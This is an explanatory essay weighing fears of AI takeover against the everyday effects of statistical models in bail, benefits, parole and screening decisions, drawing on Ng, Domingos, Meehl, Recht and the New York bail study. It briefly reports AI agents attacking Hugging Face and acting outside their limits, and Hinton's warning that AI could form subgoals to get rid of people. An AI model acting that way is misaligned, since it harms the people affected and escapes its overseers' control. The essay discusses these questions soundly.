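# Are fears of an AI takeover premature compared with the risks of automating routine decisions?

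## What does the argument say, and who has made it?

Since about 2015, a number of computer scientists, economists and columnists have argued that the public worries about the wrong danger from artificial intelligence (AI). People fear a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against the will of the people they affect. The critics call that danger imaginary or remote, and want more attention paid to software that already helps decide who gets bail, benefits, a job or medical treatment.

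Few of them spell the argument out in full. Put together from its various versions, it has four premises:

1. Takeover is impossible, or very far off.
2. Nobody can do anything useful about it yet.
3. The use of statistical models in routine decisions matters now.
4. Attention is limited, so concern should move from takeover to routine decisions.

A routine decision is one that somebody makes many times in similar form, with few possible answers, such as whether to grant bail or flag a benefit claim. A statistical model is a formula that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction, using how similar past cases turned out. Some of these formulas are short enough to work out on paper. Others come from machine learning. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Worrall (2015), for *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, that machine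 learning means programming a computer to learn by itself from data, whereas ordinary programming means telling it in painstaking detail what to do.

The first premise is either that takeover is impossible (the strong form) or that it is merely distant (the weak form). Only critics who hold the weak form also need the second premise, because a distant danger can still require work today if the defence has a long lead time, the time from starting work to having the defence ready. For example, if a sea wall takes thirty years to build, work must start now to be ready for a flood due in thirty years.

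The fourth premise assumes that worry about takeover uses up attention that would otherwise go to automated decisions about bail and benefits. That is a claim about how people and governments behave, and it could be false. The premise also assumes some way of comparing the two dangers. The usual way is to compare their expected losses, which the critics seldom calculate. Expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million pounds has the same expected loss as the certain loss of a thousand.

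### Too much automation, or too little?

The critics disagree about the third premise, often without noticing. Some think that organisations trust statistical models too much, while others think that organisations use them too little. A hypothetical benefits office can illustrate both views.

Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims a year and 200 of them contain a false statement. The base rate, meaning how common an outcome is in the whole group, is 2 per cent. A model scores every claim from the records on file and flags the high scores. Suppose it flags 180 of the 200 false claims and 490, or 5 per cent, of the 9,800 honest ones. The office now has 670 flagged claims, and nearly three quarters of them are false positives, meaning cases wrongly flagged. Most of the people flagged have done nothing wrong, even though the model is fairly accurate, because honest claimants vastly outnumber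 dishonest ones and a small error rate among them produces a lot of errors.

Someone worried about too much automation objects that the office stops payment on all 670 claims at once, leaving 490 honest households without money until somebody hears their appeal. Clerks let the flag stand even when the file shows that a claim is sound, an example of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The office also fitted its model to claims that earlier investigators had caught. Being caught is only a proxy for cheating, a measurable quantity that the model predicts in place of the thing its users care about. If investigators spent those years visiting homes in one district, people from that district will score high whatever they do. The critic's remedy is to restrain the system with a human check before any payment stops, a quick appeal and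 an audit of who bears the errors, or else to scrap it.

People who worry about too little automation compare the model with what the office did before. Its clerks chose 670 claims to check by clinical judgment, which is an expert's prediction made without a fixed formula (the term covers clerks and judges as well as doctors). Suppose they found 60 bad claims, missed 140, and put 610 honest people through a check. With the same number of checks, the model finds three times as many bad claims and troubles 120 fewer honest people. If the managers drop it after a newspaper reports one absurd flag, and return to hunches that did worse, they show algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human judge to a model even after seeing that the model does better. On this view, the remedy is to use the model in more offices and make staff give reasons when they overrule it. Support for this view goes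 back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found in the 1950s that simple formulas generally did at least as well as experts. More recently, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods has described the resistance as a bias against machines.

Both descriptions can be true of the same office. Which matters more depends on how good the clerks were and on whether a flag leads to a polite letter or an empty bank account. But the remedies conflict, because a law requiring a clerk to decide every claim unaided would please one set of critics and confirm the fears of the other. Knowing that "routine automation matters now" is therefore not yet enough to decide what to do.

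### From Mars to the benefit office

The best-known line in this debate comes from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared efforts to keep AI from going bad to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars" and said he worked on neither.

Ng granted that people might one day die of pollution on a crowded Mars, but said that working on the problem now was just not productive. His stated reason was about usefulness, though people usually repeat the remark as a claim about distance. He did also think the danger distant, "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands", but added that he didn't know. The remark therefore belongs to the second premise at least as much as to the first. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and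 Long-Term*, read him the same way. They quote another version, in which Ng asked how anyone could worry productively about a planet nobody has set foot on, and they take it as doubt about whether research on advanced AI can achieve anything yet.

He used the image again at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he said, according to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He didn't want to sit on a committee on the subject, but he didn't object to other people forming them, which is a much milder position than telling everyone to stop discussing it.

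Ng's worry was about jobs. In the Splinter interview, he expected smart machines to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. In 2016 he predicted job losses "in the next couple of years" and suggested paying people to study. This near-term worry is about workers, such as the clerks in a benefit office. It has little to do with the argument about routine decisions, which is about whether the office decides people's claims well.

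Ng once offered job loss as the serious alternative to worrying about takeover, but he has since changed his mind. In January 2026 he called AI-related job loss to date "overhyped" and said AI could do 30 to 40 per cent of the work in many jobs, as Storyboard18's *Davos 2026* (2026) reports. At an event in Delhi that October, he said AI was "just not good enough to destroy the vast majority of jobs", according to NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There*. He has also become more dismissive of takeover. At the same event he called talk of wiping out humanity "ridiculous", because "technology just doesn't work that way", and accused companies of using such fears to impress investors and get governments to block free competitors, as NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports.

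Ng's position on the second premise has moved in the opposite direction. By October 2026 AI agents, systems that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps, had attacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face. Ng called this a set of "engineering problems to be solved" and compared it to making aircraft safer by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He said there was "important engineering work" to do to corral AI systems. A month earlier he had told Bloomberg TV that extinction fears could distract from practical safety work, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. In 2015 he knew of nothing productive to do about AI that turns on people, but in 2026 he thinks there is plenty to do about AI systems that act outside their limits, though he objects to describing that work as preventing extinction.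 Some of the people he disagrees with could do the same work.

Domingos supplied the other famous line in his book *The Master Algorithm* (2015). He wrote that people are afraid of very clever computers taking over one day, whereas the trouble he saw was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". His department at the University of Washington quoted him making a similar point that April in *UW CSE’s Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future* (2015). The joke uses "taken over" in two senses. Computers choose search results and screen applicants because people gave them those jobs, and people could, with some trouble, take them back. A takeover in the other sense would mean lasting control against people's will.

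Domingos's line was a call for smarter machines, not a complaint about too much automation. In Financial Sense's *One Algorithm to Rule Them All*, he said that computers already make many decisions for us and that we are better off if they are more intelligent. He told Worrall that medical diagnosis is in many ways routine work, and that a simple algorithm with a database of patient records can learn to diagnose diabetes or breast cancer better than people who spent years in medical school. That puts him closer to the critics who see too little automation. But he also warned against misplaced trust. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (2018), he pointed out that AI systems lack common sense and might mistake a person crossing the street for a windblown plastic bag.

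Domingos's case for the first premise is also quite different from Ng's. The book put the chance of takeover by a system with his "master algorithm" (a hoped-for method that could learn anything from data) at zero, unless people were foolish enough to program a computer to put itself above them. The 2018 article argues that such systems have no will of their own, because programmers set the goals, the goals stay fixed as the system improves, and people can check the results. This argument hardly depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. In the profile *Pedro Domingos*, he estimates that AI matching human abilities in general is "a hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude" away, which means anywhere from ten years to a thousand.

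Domingos weakens his argument in the same 2018 article by conceding that AI systems are liable to take instructions too literally and deliver what we asked for instead of what we wanted. People who fear a takeover start from much the same observation, which applies even if a system has no will of its own. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit, that AI could derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, even if nobody intended harm. Domingos can answer that people would notice and correct the error. The disagreement is then about how well people can check a very capable system, and his remark that AI has no will does not settle that.

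### The later restatements

*Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, published several versions of this argument over the next few years. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) wrote that putting existing technology into use could save many thousands of lives, an early statement of the case that society automates too little. They also treated control of AI as a problem, and discussed systems that monitor their own behaviour and check it against the designer's intentions. *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, a viewpoint article in the same magazine, has a sharper version, in which fear of takeover does harm because the story of machines escaping control risks "delaying or derailing practical applications".

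Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, had the opposite worry, that people credit narrow systems with too much intelligence. His example was a diagnostic program that recommends the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range. In the same issue, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, set out technical objections to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and named job losses as the real threat. By then, critics had dismissed the same danger in favour of three different near-term ones: unused tools, overtrusted tools and unemployment. A 2016 guest commentary in GeekWire had already urged a series of White House workshops on AI to concentrate on jobs because arguments about extinction "distract us".

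The economist Gary Smith illustrated the case against trusting computers too much in *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*, written for Oxford University Press. He invented 1,000 people, half of whom had suffered heart attacks, and used a random number generator to fill in their spending in 100 categories. By chance, the people without heart attacks had spent more on small appliances and household paper products. A person would laugh at this pattern, but Smith wrote that a computer would take it seriously because it does not know what a heart attack is. He added that businesses and governments now rely on such patterns to assess loan and job applications. He concluded that the real danger is that "we think computers are smarter than us".

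The demonstration is sound but limited. If someone tests 100 random categories at the usual 5% significance threshold, about five will look meaningful by chance. But the standard precaution is to try the formula on people whose data weren't used to make it, and there the paper-towel effect would almost certainly vanish. Smith's example counts against models that nobody has tested on new cases and models hidden from anyone who could test them, but not against a benefit model whose errors the office has measured. Smith also borrowed a quip about takeover, which asks how machines could rule the world when they can't tell what "it" refers to in a simple sentence. Language models can now do this, so that part of his article is out of date, though the heart-attack example is not.

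Columnists made the argument again in the autumn of 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents and a researcher's public resignation from the AI company Anthropic. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) accepts that extinction deserves some attention but thinks that focusing on it ignores present problems, which often come from "people overrating the technology's capabilities". He blames the bombing of an elementary school on the American military's reliance on AI for targeting in Iran, and cites an allegation that the insurer UnitedHealth used a model with a massive error rate to deny claims.

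The Finland-Swedish columnist Linda Mannila comes closest to the argument set out above. In *Kommer AI att döda oss alla?* ("Will AI kill us all?"), published in Åbo Underrättelser, she accepts that the agents' behaviour is a reason to take safety seriously. But the real scandals, she writes, have been automated systems that wrongly identified families as benefit cheats, marked people as likely reoffenders, refused credit on grounds of age and mother tongue, and screened out women's job applications. These harms required only that people trust a system and that the checks on it fail, not that a machine have a will of its own. She also objects to putting percentages on human extinction because, unlike with air crashes, there are no past cases to count, so the figures are subjective guesses. This objection leaves open whether the probability is small.

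The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* has a similar title but makes a different complaint. It is about AI that is "fully obedient to its human masters", and its main example is the Israeli army's use of a system called Lavender to draw up kill lists. Improving accuracy or eliminating automation bias would not answer this objection, because it concerns what the users set out to do.

*The Other AIs*, a late-September column in The Contrarian, gives the plainest recent statement of the fourth premise, that speculation about how AI might one day behave by itself crowds out discussion of the choices AI companies make today. But it also welcomes the fact that the scare has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. If the scare has had that effect, fear of takeover may have drawn some attention to AI's everyday harms as well as away from them.

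### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

Much of this debate uses the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone object that these labels combine four dimensions that can vary separately, each of which is a matter of degree. The table applies these dimensions to the benefit office and to takeover as Ng pictured it in 2015.

| Dimension | Question | Benefit scoring | Takeover, as Ng saw it in 2015 |
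|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts | When do the effects fall? | Now | Perhaps centuries ahead |
| Capabilities | How advanced is the AI? | Existing models | Far beyond existing systems |
| Certainty | How well do we understand the problem? | Fairly well | Hardly at all |
| Extremity | How large is the harm? | Serious for each household | Possibly everyone |

The rows of the table can vary independently, although its columns make the two dangers look like opposites and the pair of labels tempting. For example, AI systems can become more capable while the likelihood of takeover remains uncertain. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. A longer time horizon would not by itself establish how likely takeover is. Existing models can also have effects that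 are not immediate. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current systems could have lasting, even irreversible, consequences for inequality, and they suspect that researchers neglect such questions because they fit neither label.

People have also argued past each other because they confused the rows. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned of extinction, with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superhuman AI was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom differed over how important the problem is and whether work on it today can achieve anything, questions that a survey about dates addresses only indirectly.

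Some of the disagreement is about moral priorities rather than AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that people differ over whether we owe more to those alive today than to those who will live later, and over whether the worst off should come first. Someone who puts the worst off first has a reason to work on benefit scoring however likely takeover is.

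## How do statistical models compare with people at routine decisions?

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to see whether anyone could predict which prisoners would offend again after release. He listed 21 facts about each man, including his age, the type of offence, whether he had offended before and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each fact 1 if it was favourable and 0 if it was unfavourable, then added up the points. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

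In his 1928 report, Burgess compared this tally with the opinions of prison psychiatrists, who had marked each man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or uncertain. For the comparison, he counted ten or more points as a prediction of success.

| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
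| Burgess's tally | 86% | 51% |

The tally matched or beat each psychiatrist in both columns, though it led the better one in each column by at most one point. It also produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could skip the hard cases. About half the men it marked as likely violators were false positives who kept to their parole.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the study a little differently. They count 3,000 parolees where Recht has 1,000, a figure they trace to a mistake in an earlier book of Meehl's. They also count three psychiatrists, who were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. On either account, a sum that a clerk could do on paper was competitive with the predictions of trained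 psychiatrists. Burgess hoped the tally would make parole more liberal and less political.

### Seventy years of comparisons

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* collected about 20 studies comparing people's predictions with statistical ones. In one of them, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test scores, school records, personality inventories and an eight-page form. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades somewhat better.

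Another study concerned electroshock treatment for schizophrenia. A scale of 30 items from the patient's history and examination correctly classified 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission and 85 per cent of those who didn't improve. The psychiatrists correctly classified 52 and 49 per cent, respectively.

Two later reviews pooled far more studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl report that the formula won in 64 of the studies, the experts won in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. They counted a difference as a win only if it was about as large as getting 60 per cent of predictions right instead of 50. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered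 only mental health practitioners and found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistics. In its strictest set of 48 comparisons, according to Recht, 52 per cent favoured the formula, 38 per cent were close and 10 per cent favoured the clinician.

Formulas outperform experts about half the time and do about as well in most other cases, so the usual summary that formulas beat experts is a bit too strong. When the two do equally well, there is still reason to use the formula if it costs less than the expert. The test conditions also mostly favored the experts. In a majority of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the experts had all of the formula's information and more, and no study gave the formula more information than the experts. Longer training and experience made little difference to the result.

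Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some field where experts reliably do better, but the eight studies that favored the experts had nothing obvious in common. They attributed these results to chance and to the experts' extra information. A clinician could reply that extra information is what a person brings to the job. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) mention an intensive-care specialist who had examined the patients and predicted outcomes better than a standard severity score. They add that a later version of the score did better than doctors' judgment.

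A formula can predict better than experts and still predict poorly. In Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, interviewers read each prisoner's file, met him and rated his risk of future crime. The parole board followed the interviewer's final recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the men released failed within a year, but the ratings were almost unrelated to which men failed. The highest correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules reached 0.22, which still accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes. These figures leave out the men the board kept in prison, who had no chance to fail, so any skill the interviewers had at spotting the most dangerous prisoners would not show up.

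### Why crude formulas do well

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist, and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that a formula could predict better than clinicians even when nobody had worked out the best weights for its inputs. Equal or random weights were enough, provided that each factor moved the prediction in the right direction.

Equal weights can do nearly as well as fitted ones because factors that predict the same outcome tend to be correlated. If ten factors each have a correlation of 0.3 with every other, then in a large group of people, scores that count all ten equally will have a correlation of 0.99 with scores that count five of them double. Both sets of scores therefore put people in almost the same order. Equal weights also can't pick up accidents of a small sample, because nobody fits them to the sample. Good weights still help a little. Grove and Meehl found that formulas with fitted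 weights did best and that plain sums of raw scores did less well.

*Psychological AI* describes a similar modern method for predicting whether defendants will turn up in court. The method selects a few factors, fits their weights and then rounds the weights, giving up precision to improve prediction. The paper contrasts this with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, which uses more than 130 undisclosed variables.

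If weights matter so little, experts probably know which facts matter but have trouble combining them. A study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal, supports this. Pathologists rated each patient's biopsy slide on nine features they thought relevant, then rated overall severity. The overall rating was nearly useless for predicting how long the patient would live, but a formula that combined the pathologists' nine ratings had some success.

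### Recht's proof

Recht thinks formulas keep winning because of how researchers set up the comparison. His argument adapts standard results from decision theory.

1. Put all cases with the same recorded data into one group. If the file holds only age and number of convictions, every 25-year-old with two convictions belongs together.
2. Choose a scoring rule S(p, y), where p is the prediction and y is the outcome, 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Judge a forecaster by the average score over all cases.
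3. A forecaster who uses only the recorded data has to give everyone in a group the same p. If a share q of the group had the outcome, the group's average score is q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).
4. The only fact about the people that appears in this expression is q. The best prediction therefore depends on the group's outcome rate and the scoring rule, and on nothing else.

The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared gap between prediction and outcome, (p − y)², so a lower score is better. Substituting it into the expression above gives an average of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Nobody working from the recorded data can reduce the second term. The first term is zero when p equals q, so the best prediction is the group's outcome rate.

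If 30 per cent of a group reoffend, a table that always predicts 0.3 has a mean squared error of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Suppose a judge is also right on average, but predicts 0.1 for half of these people and 0.5 for the other half, depending on mood or the time of day. Each prediction is off by 0.2, which adds 0.2², or 0.04, and brings the judge's error to 0.25. A formula avoids this added error because it gives the same answer to the same facts every time.

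But suppose the judge gives different predictions because of something noticed in court that the file leaves out, and the people who got 0.5 really do reoffend half the time, while the others reoffend one time in ten. The judge's score is then 0.17, which beats the table's. This judge and the wavering one both give different answers for people with the same file, so we can only tell them apart by checking whether the people given higher predictions reoffend more often.

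Meehl gave an example in which a person would predict better than a statistical table. The table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A person would lower the prediction to near zero, while the table's would stay at 90 per cent because it doesn't account for the injury. Meehl accepted that experts can sometimes spot such exceptions, but he thought they should record how often they are right when they say a case is different. If that record is worse than the table's, he thought people should ignore the expert.

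The evidence on experts' record is unfavorable. Dawes and colleagues describe research that splits people's judgments into three parts: random variation, a part that a simple formula could reproduce from the recorded facts, and a consistent remainder that might be intuition. Only the part that a formula could reproduce was related to the outcomes.

Dawes also worked out a cut-off on grades and test scores that would have removed 55 per cent of the applicants whom a graduate admissions committee had considered and rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. The next year he told the University of Oregon committee that he was applying the cut-off, but secretly let through applicants below it who seemed to have some special strength. No one on the committee noticed, or rated any of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of getting in. This is good evidence that the cut-off could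 save the committee time, but weaker evidence that it was right, because nobody found out how those applicants would have done.

### Is the contest fair?

The proof assumes that there are only a few possible outcomes, such as reoffending or not. Meehl thought that clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. The proof also assumes that both sides have the same information, in a form a machine can read, and that the forecaster's score is an average over many cases. Finally, the future has to resemble the past, because in practice forecasters don't know q in advance and have to estimate it from earlier cases.

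Because of that last condition, Recht's statement that statistical prediction is "never worse" holds for the best possible formula, but not for every formula an office might buy. In the group above, a table built from old or scanty records might predict 0.55 when the true rate is 0.3. It would score about 0.27, worse than the moody judge. Recht warns that formulas become outdated as populations change, and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they lose their value within years.

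His main objection is that once everybody agrees to judge predictions by how they do on average, a rule built from averages is bound to win, so the game is "rigged". He calls this metrical determinism, because the choice of measure decides which procedure is best. People care about their own case, he argues, and a family doctor or trial judge may weigh things that the score leaves out.

Part of this complaint is older than Meehl's book. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because his future depends on his own life and not on other people's. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill had a good reply to such arguments. If every patient is unique, he said, a doctor has no basis for choosing a treatment either, because the doctor also relies on what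 happened to earlier patients.

Hill's reply answers the claim that experts escape statistics by looking at the individual, but not Recht's narrower point that the score may leave out something important. A parole board that decides thousands of cases can reasonably ask how many mistakes it makes in total, and an average is the right measure for that. But if the score counts only reoffending, it doesn't show whether prisoners had a fair hearing or whether a mistaken refusal is worse than a mistaken release. Recht's argument shows that these studies can't settle whether people would do better than models if the score included such things.

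### Bail in New York

Another weakness of the older studies, which the Pennsylvania figures illustrate, was that researchers could usually see how a decision turned out only for the people who had been released, hired or admitted. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail decisions in New York City.

Bail decisions are unusually well suited to comparing people with models. The judge decides only whether to hold the defendant until trial, and under New York law at the time, that decision was supposed to depend on one prediction, whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The model used the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race. It consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees, which are many small flow charts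 built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The researchers tested it on cases they hadn't used to build it.

The judges' decisions matched the model's risk ratings for most low-risk defendants but often not for the riskiest. According to the 2017 working paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, the judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated riskiest. Of those released, 56 per cent missed a court date. The judges may have recognised the risk and released them anyway because they thought jail too harsh. To find out, the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so both groups see similar defendants. If judges rank defendants by risk and differ only in how much risk they accept, a stricter judge should jail the riskiest of the defendants whom a lenient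 judge would release.

Stricter judges often jailed lower-risk defendants while releasing riskier ones. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth jailed a further 6.6 in every hundred. These extra people could all have come from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third of them did. The extra jailing cut missed court dates by 9.9 per cent. Had the judges followed the model's ranking, the same amount of extra jailing would have cut them by 20.1 per cent. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done, because it only considers jailing people whom lenient judges had released, and what those people did is known.

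If the model made every decision, it could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as before, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more missed dates. These headline figures involve more guesswork because the model would release some people whom the judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The researchers estimated this from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records.

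The broken-leg problem could arise here too. Judges may have jailed certain young men because of gang tattoos that aren't in the file, and those men may really have been riskier than others with the same record. To test this, the researchers made the most pessimistic assumption available, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The model still kept 58 per cent of its gain on missed court dates and 44 per cent of its gain on jailing, equivalent to falls of about 14 and 18.5 per cent respectively. These estimates are much smaller than the headline figures, but also much harder to dispute.

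They then built a second model to predict what a judge would decide, instead of what a defendant would do. Releasing the defendants whom this model rated most likely to be released produced better results than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, whether mood or a defendant's appearance, made their decisions worse on average. The judges behaved more like the judge who scored 0.25 in the earlier example than the one who scored 0.17.

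Judges may care about more than missed court dates, but the model would also have reduced rearrests, including those for violent crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found versions of it that kept the gains while reducing racial disparities in jail. In a national dataset of about 151,000 felony defendants, the gains were smaller, at either 18.8 per cent less crime or 24.5 per cent less jailing. All these figures come from simulations that assume judges always follow the model, but real judges often overrule such scores.

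Ashesh Rambachan later analysed New York bail decisions and reached a more cautious conclusion. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk, as reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be much higher, but this estimate doesn't show that judges in general predict badly.

There is also some evidence that particular models predict little better than people do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid paid 400 people online to each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guess who would reoffend within two years. The guesses were right 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS, which is a poor result for a commercial product. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary judgment in court,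 because the participants read a short summary in which somebody had already picked out the facts. Einhorn's Hodgkin's study suggests that people's judgment suffers when they have to combine many facts for themselves.

Bail is also easier than many similar decisions, such as sentencing. Sentencing involves punishment, deterrence and remorse as well as risk, and Kleinberg and colleagues say it would be foolish to claim better sentences merely from better predictions of reoffending. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, a set of notes begun in 2004, endorses the further objection that predicting whether somebody will reoffend under current conditions is different from predicting how a longer or shorter sentence would change that, so a model can do the first well without being able to do the second.

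### From mammograms to medical notes

Unlike simulations, a randomised trial can show what happens when people work with a model. In the Swedish MASAI trial, 105,934 women had breast screening either in the usual way, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, or with help from AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

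*The Lancet* published the trial's final results in January 2026. The main measure was interval cancers, those that screening missed and doctors found before the next round or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is the 12 per cent cut in AusDoc's headline, but the difference could easily be chance. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent with AI, and it narrowly did so, since the data fit anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more.

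In the trial, screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women who didn't have cancer. Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial supports using the software, but it doesn't show that the software reads mammograms better than a radiologist, because a radiologist still read every image. The reduction in reading came mostly from using the software to make the routine decision about which images needed a second reading.

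MASAI also shows how much easier it has become to meet Meehl's condition that data be machine-readable. In 1954 a machine could use an X-ray only after a person had looked at it and written down some numbers, as the pathologists did with their slides. In 1986 Meehl noted that computers could still barely recognise printed characters. Recht points out that language models can now process electronic health records, so the range of machine-readable data keeps growing.

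He offers this as an observation and doesn't test whether it improves predictions. It might, because if doctors write down what they notice but combine it badly, a system that could turn their notes into consistent ratings would give the formula much of the information that only the expert used to have, such as the broken leg. But notes can also record a doctor's hunch or an earlier mistake, and a hospital still needs to know how past cases turned out and to have chosen the right outcome to predict. A language model that writes a confident paragraph about each patient hasn't met Meehl's standard until somebody has counted how often it is right.

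### When better prediction isn't the best use of money

Even if a model predicts better than the staff, it may still be a poor use of money. A school with five counsellors and 500 struggling pupils, for example, could hire a sixth counsellor instead of buying a more accurate model to choose which pupils get help.

In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Perdomo (2024) works out when hiring an extra counsellor is a better use of money than improving prediction. His prediction-access ratio is the benefit of serving slightly more people divided by the benefit of slightly improving prediction. In his simplest case, where the benefit of help follows a bell curve across people, the ratio is γ/α. α is the share of people the programme can serve, and γ is the square root of the share of variation in benefit that the model explains.

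If a model explains 4 per cent of the variation, so that γ is 0.2, and a programme has room for 2 per cent of the people, the ratio is 10. Raising α by 0.01, which means one more place for every hundred people, does about ten times as much good as raising γ by 0.01. The better prediction is worth buying only if it costs less than a tenth as much as adding those places. The weak model isn't much of a handicap in this example, because nearly everyone would gain from the help and hardly anyone is getting it.

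In *Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) used German employment records to simulate an office that can help 100 of every 1,000 jobseekers and wants to reach the 15 per cent who would otherwise be out of work longest. Choosing at random would reach 15 of them, a model built on the records reached 42, and perfect foresight would reach 100. The model reached nearly three times as many as chance would, but a better one could still reach many more. The possible improvement shrinks as the office gets more places, since an office that can help everybody has no need to choose.

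The researchers then asked whether caseworkers should spend an hour interviewing each jobseeker over 35 whose work history was missing from the records, or use those hours to help more people, at four hours each. The interviews would be the better use of time only if they cut the typical prediction error for this group by at least 20 per cent. That would make predictions for this group more accurate than for everyone else, since a cut of 17 per cent would make them equally accurate. The office would therefore probably do more good by keeping its existing model and helping more people.

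Perdomo's result applies to things that most people would be glad to receive, such as tutoring or a vaccine. He says it doesn't cover harms, so it leaves out bail decisions and the fraud flags in the imaginary benefits office. Offering tutoring to more pupils mostly helps them, even if the school picks them badly. But the model's accuracy matters a great deal in fraud detection, because flagging more claimants puts more honest households through an investigation.

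## Are such models used too little?

An organisation uses a model too little if it doesn't use a tested model that would leave people better off at an acceptable cost, or if its staff make things worse by overruling such a model. Good accuracy alone doesn't show under-use, because the imaginary benefits office could still leave claimants worse off than before if it stopped payment to everyone the model flagged. To show under-use, somebody has to track what happens to people after the decision and compare the results and costs with those of the office's current method.

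### Models that pay for themselves

The strongest case for under-use comes from public finance. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, worked out the marginal value of public funds for four uses of statistical models. This measure is the benefit to the people a policy affects, divided by its net cost to the government:

MVPF = ΔW / (ΔE − ΔC)

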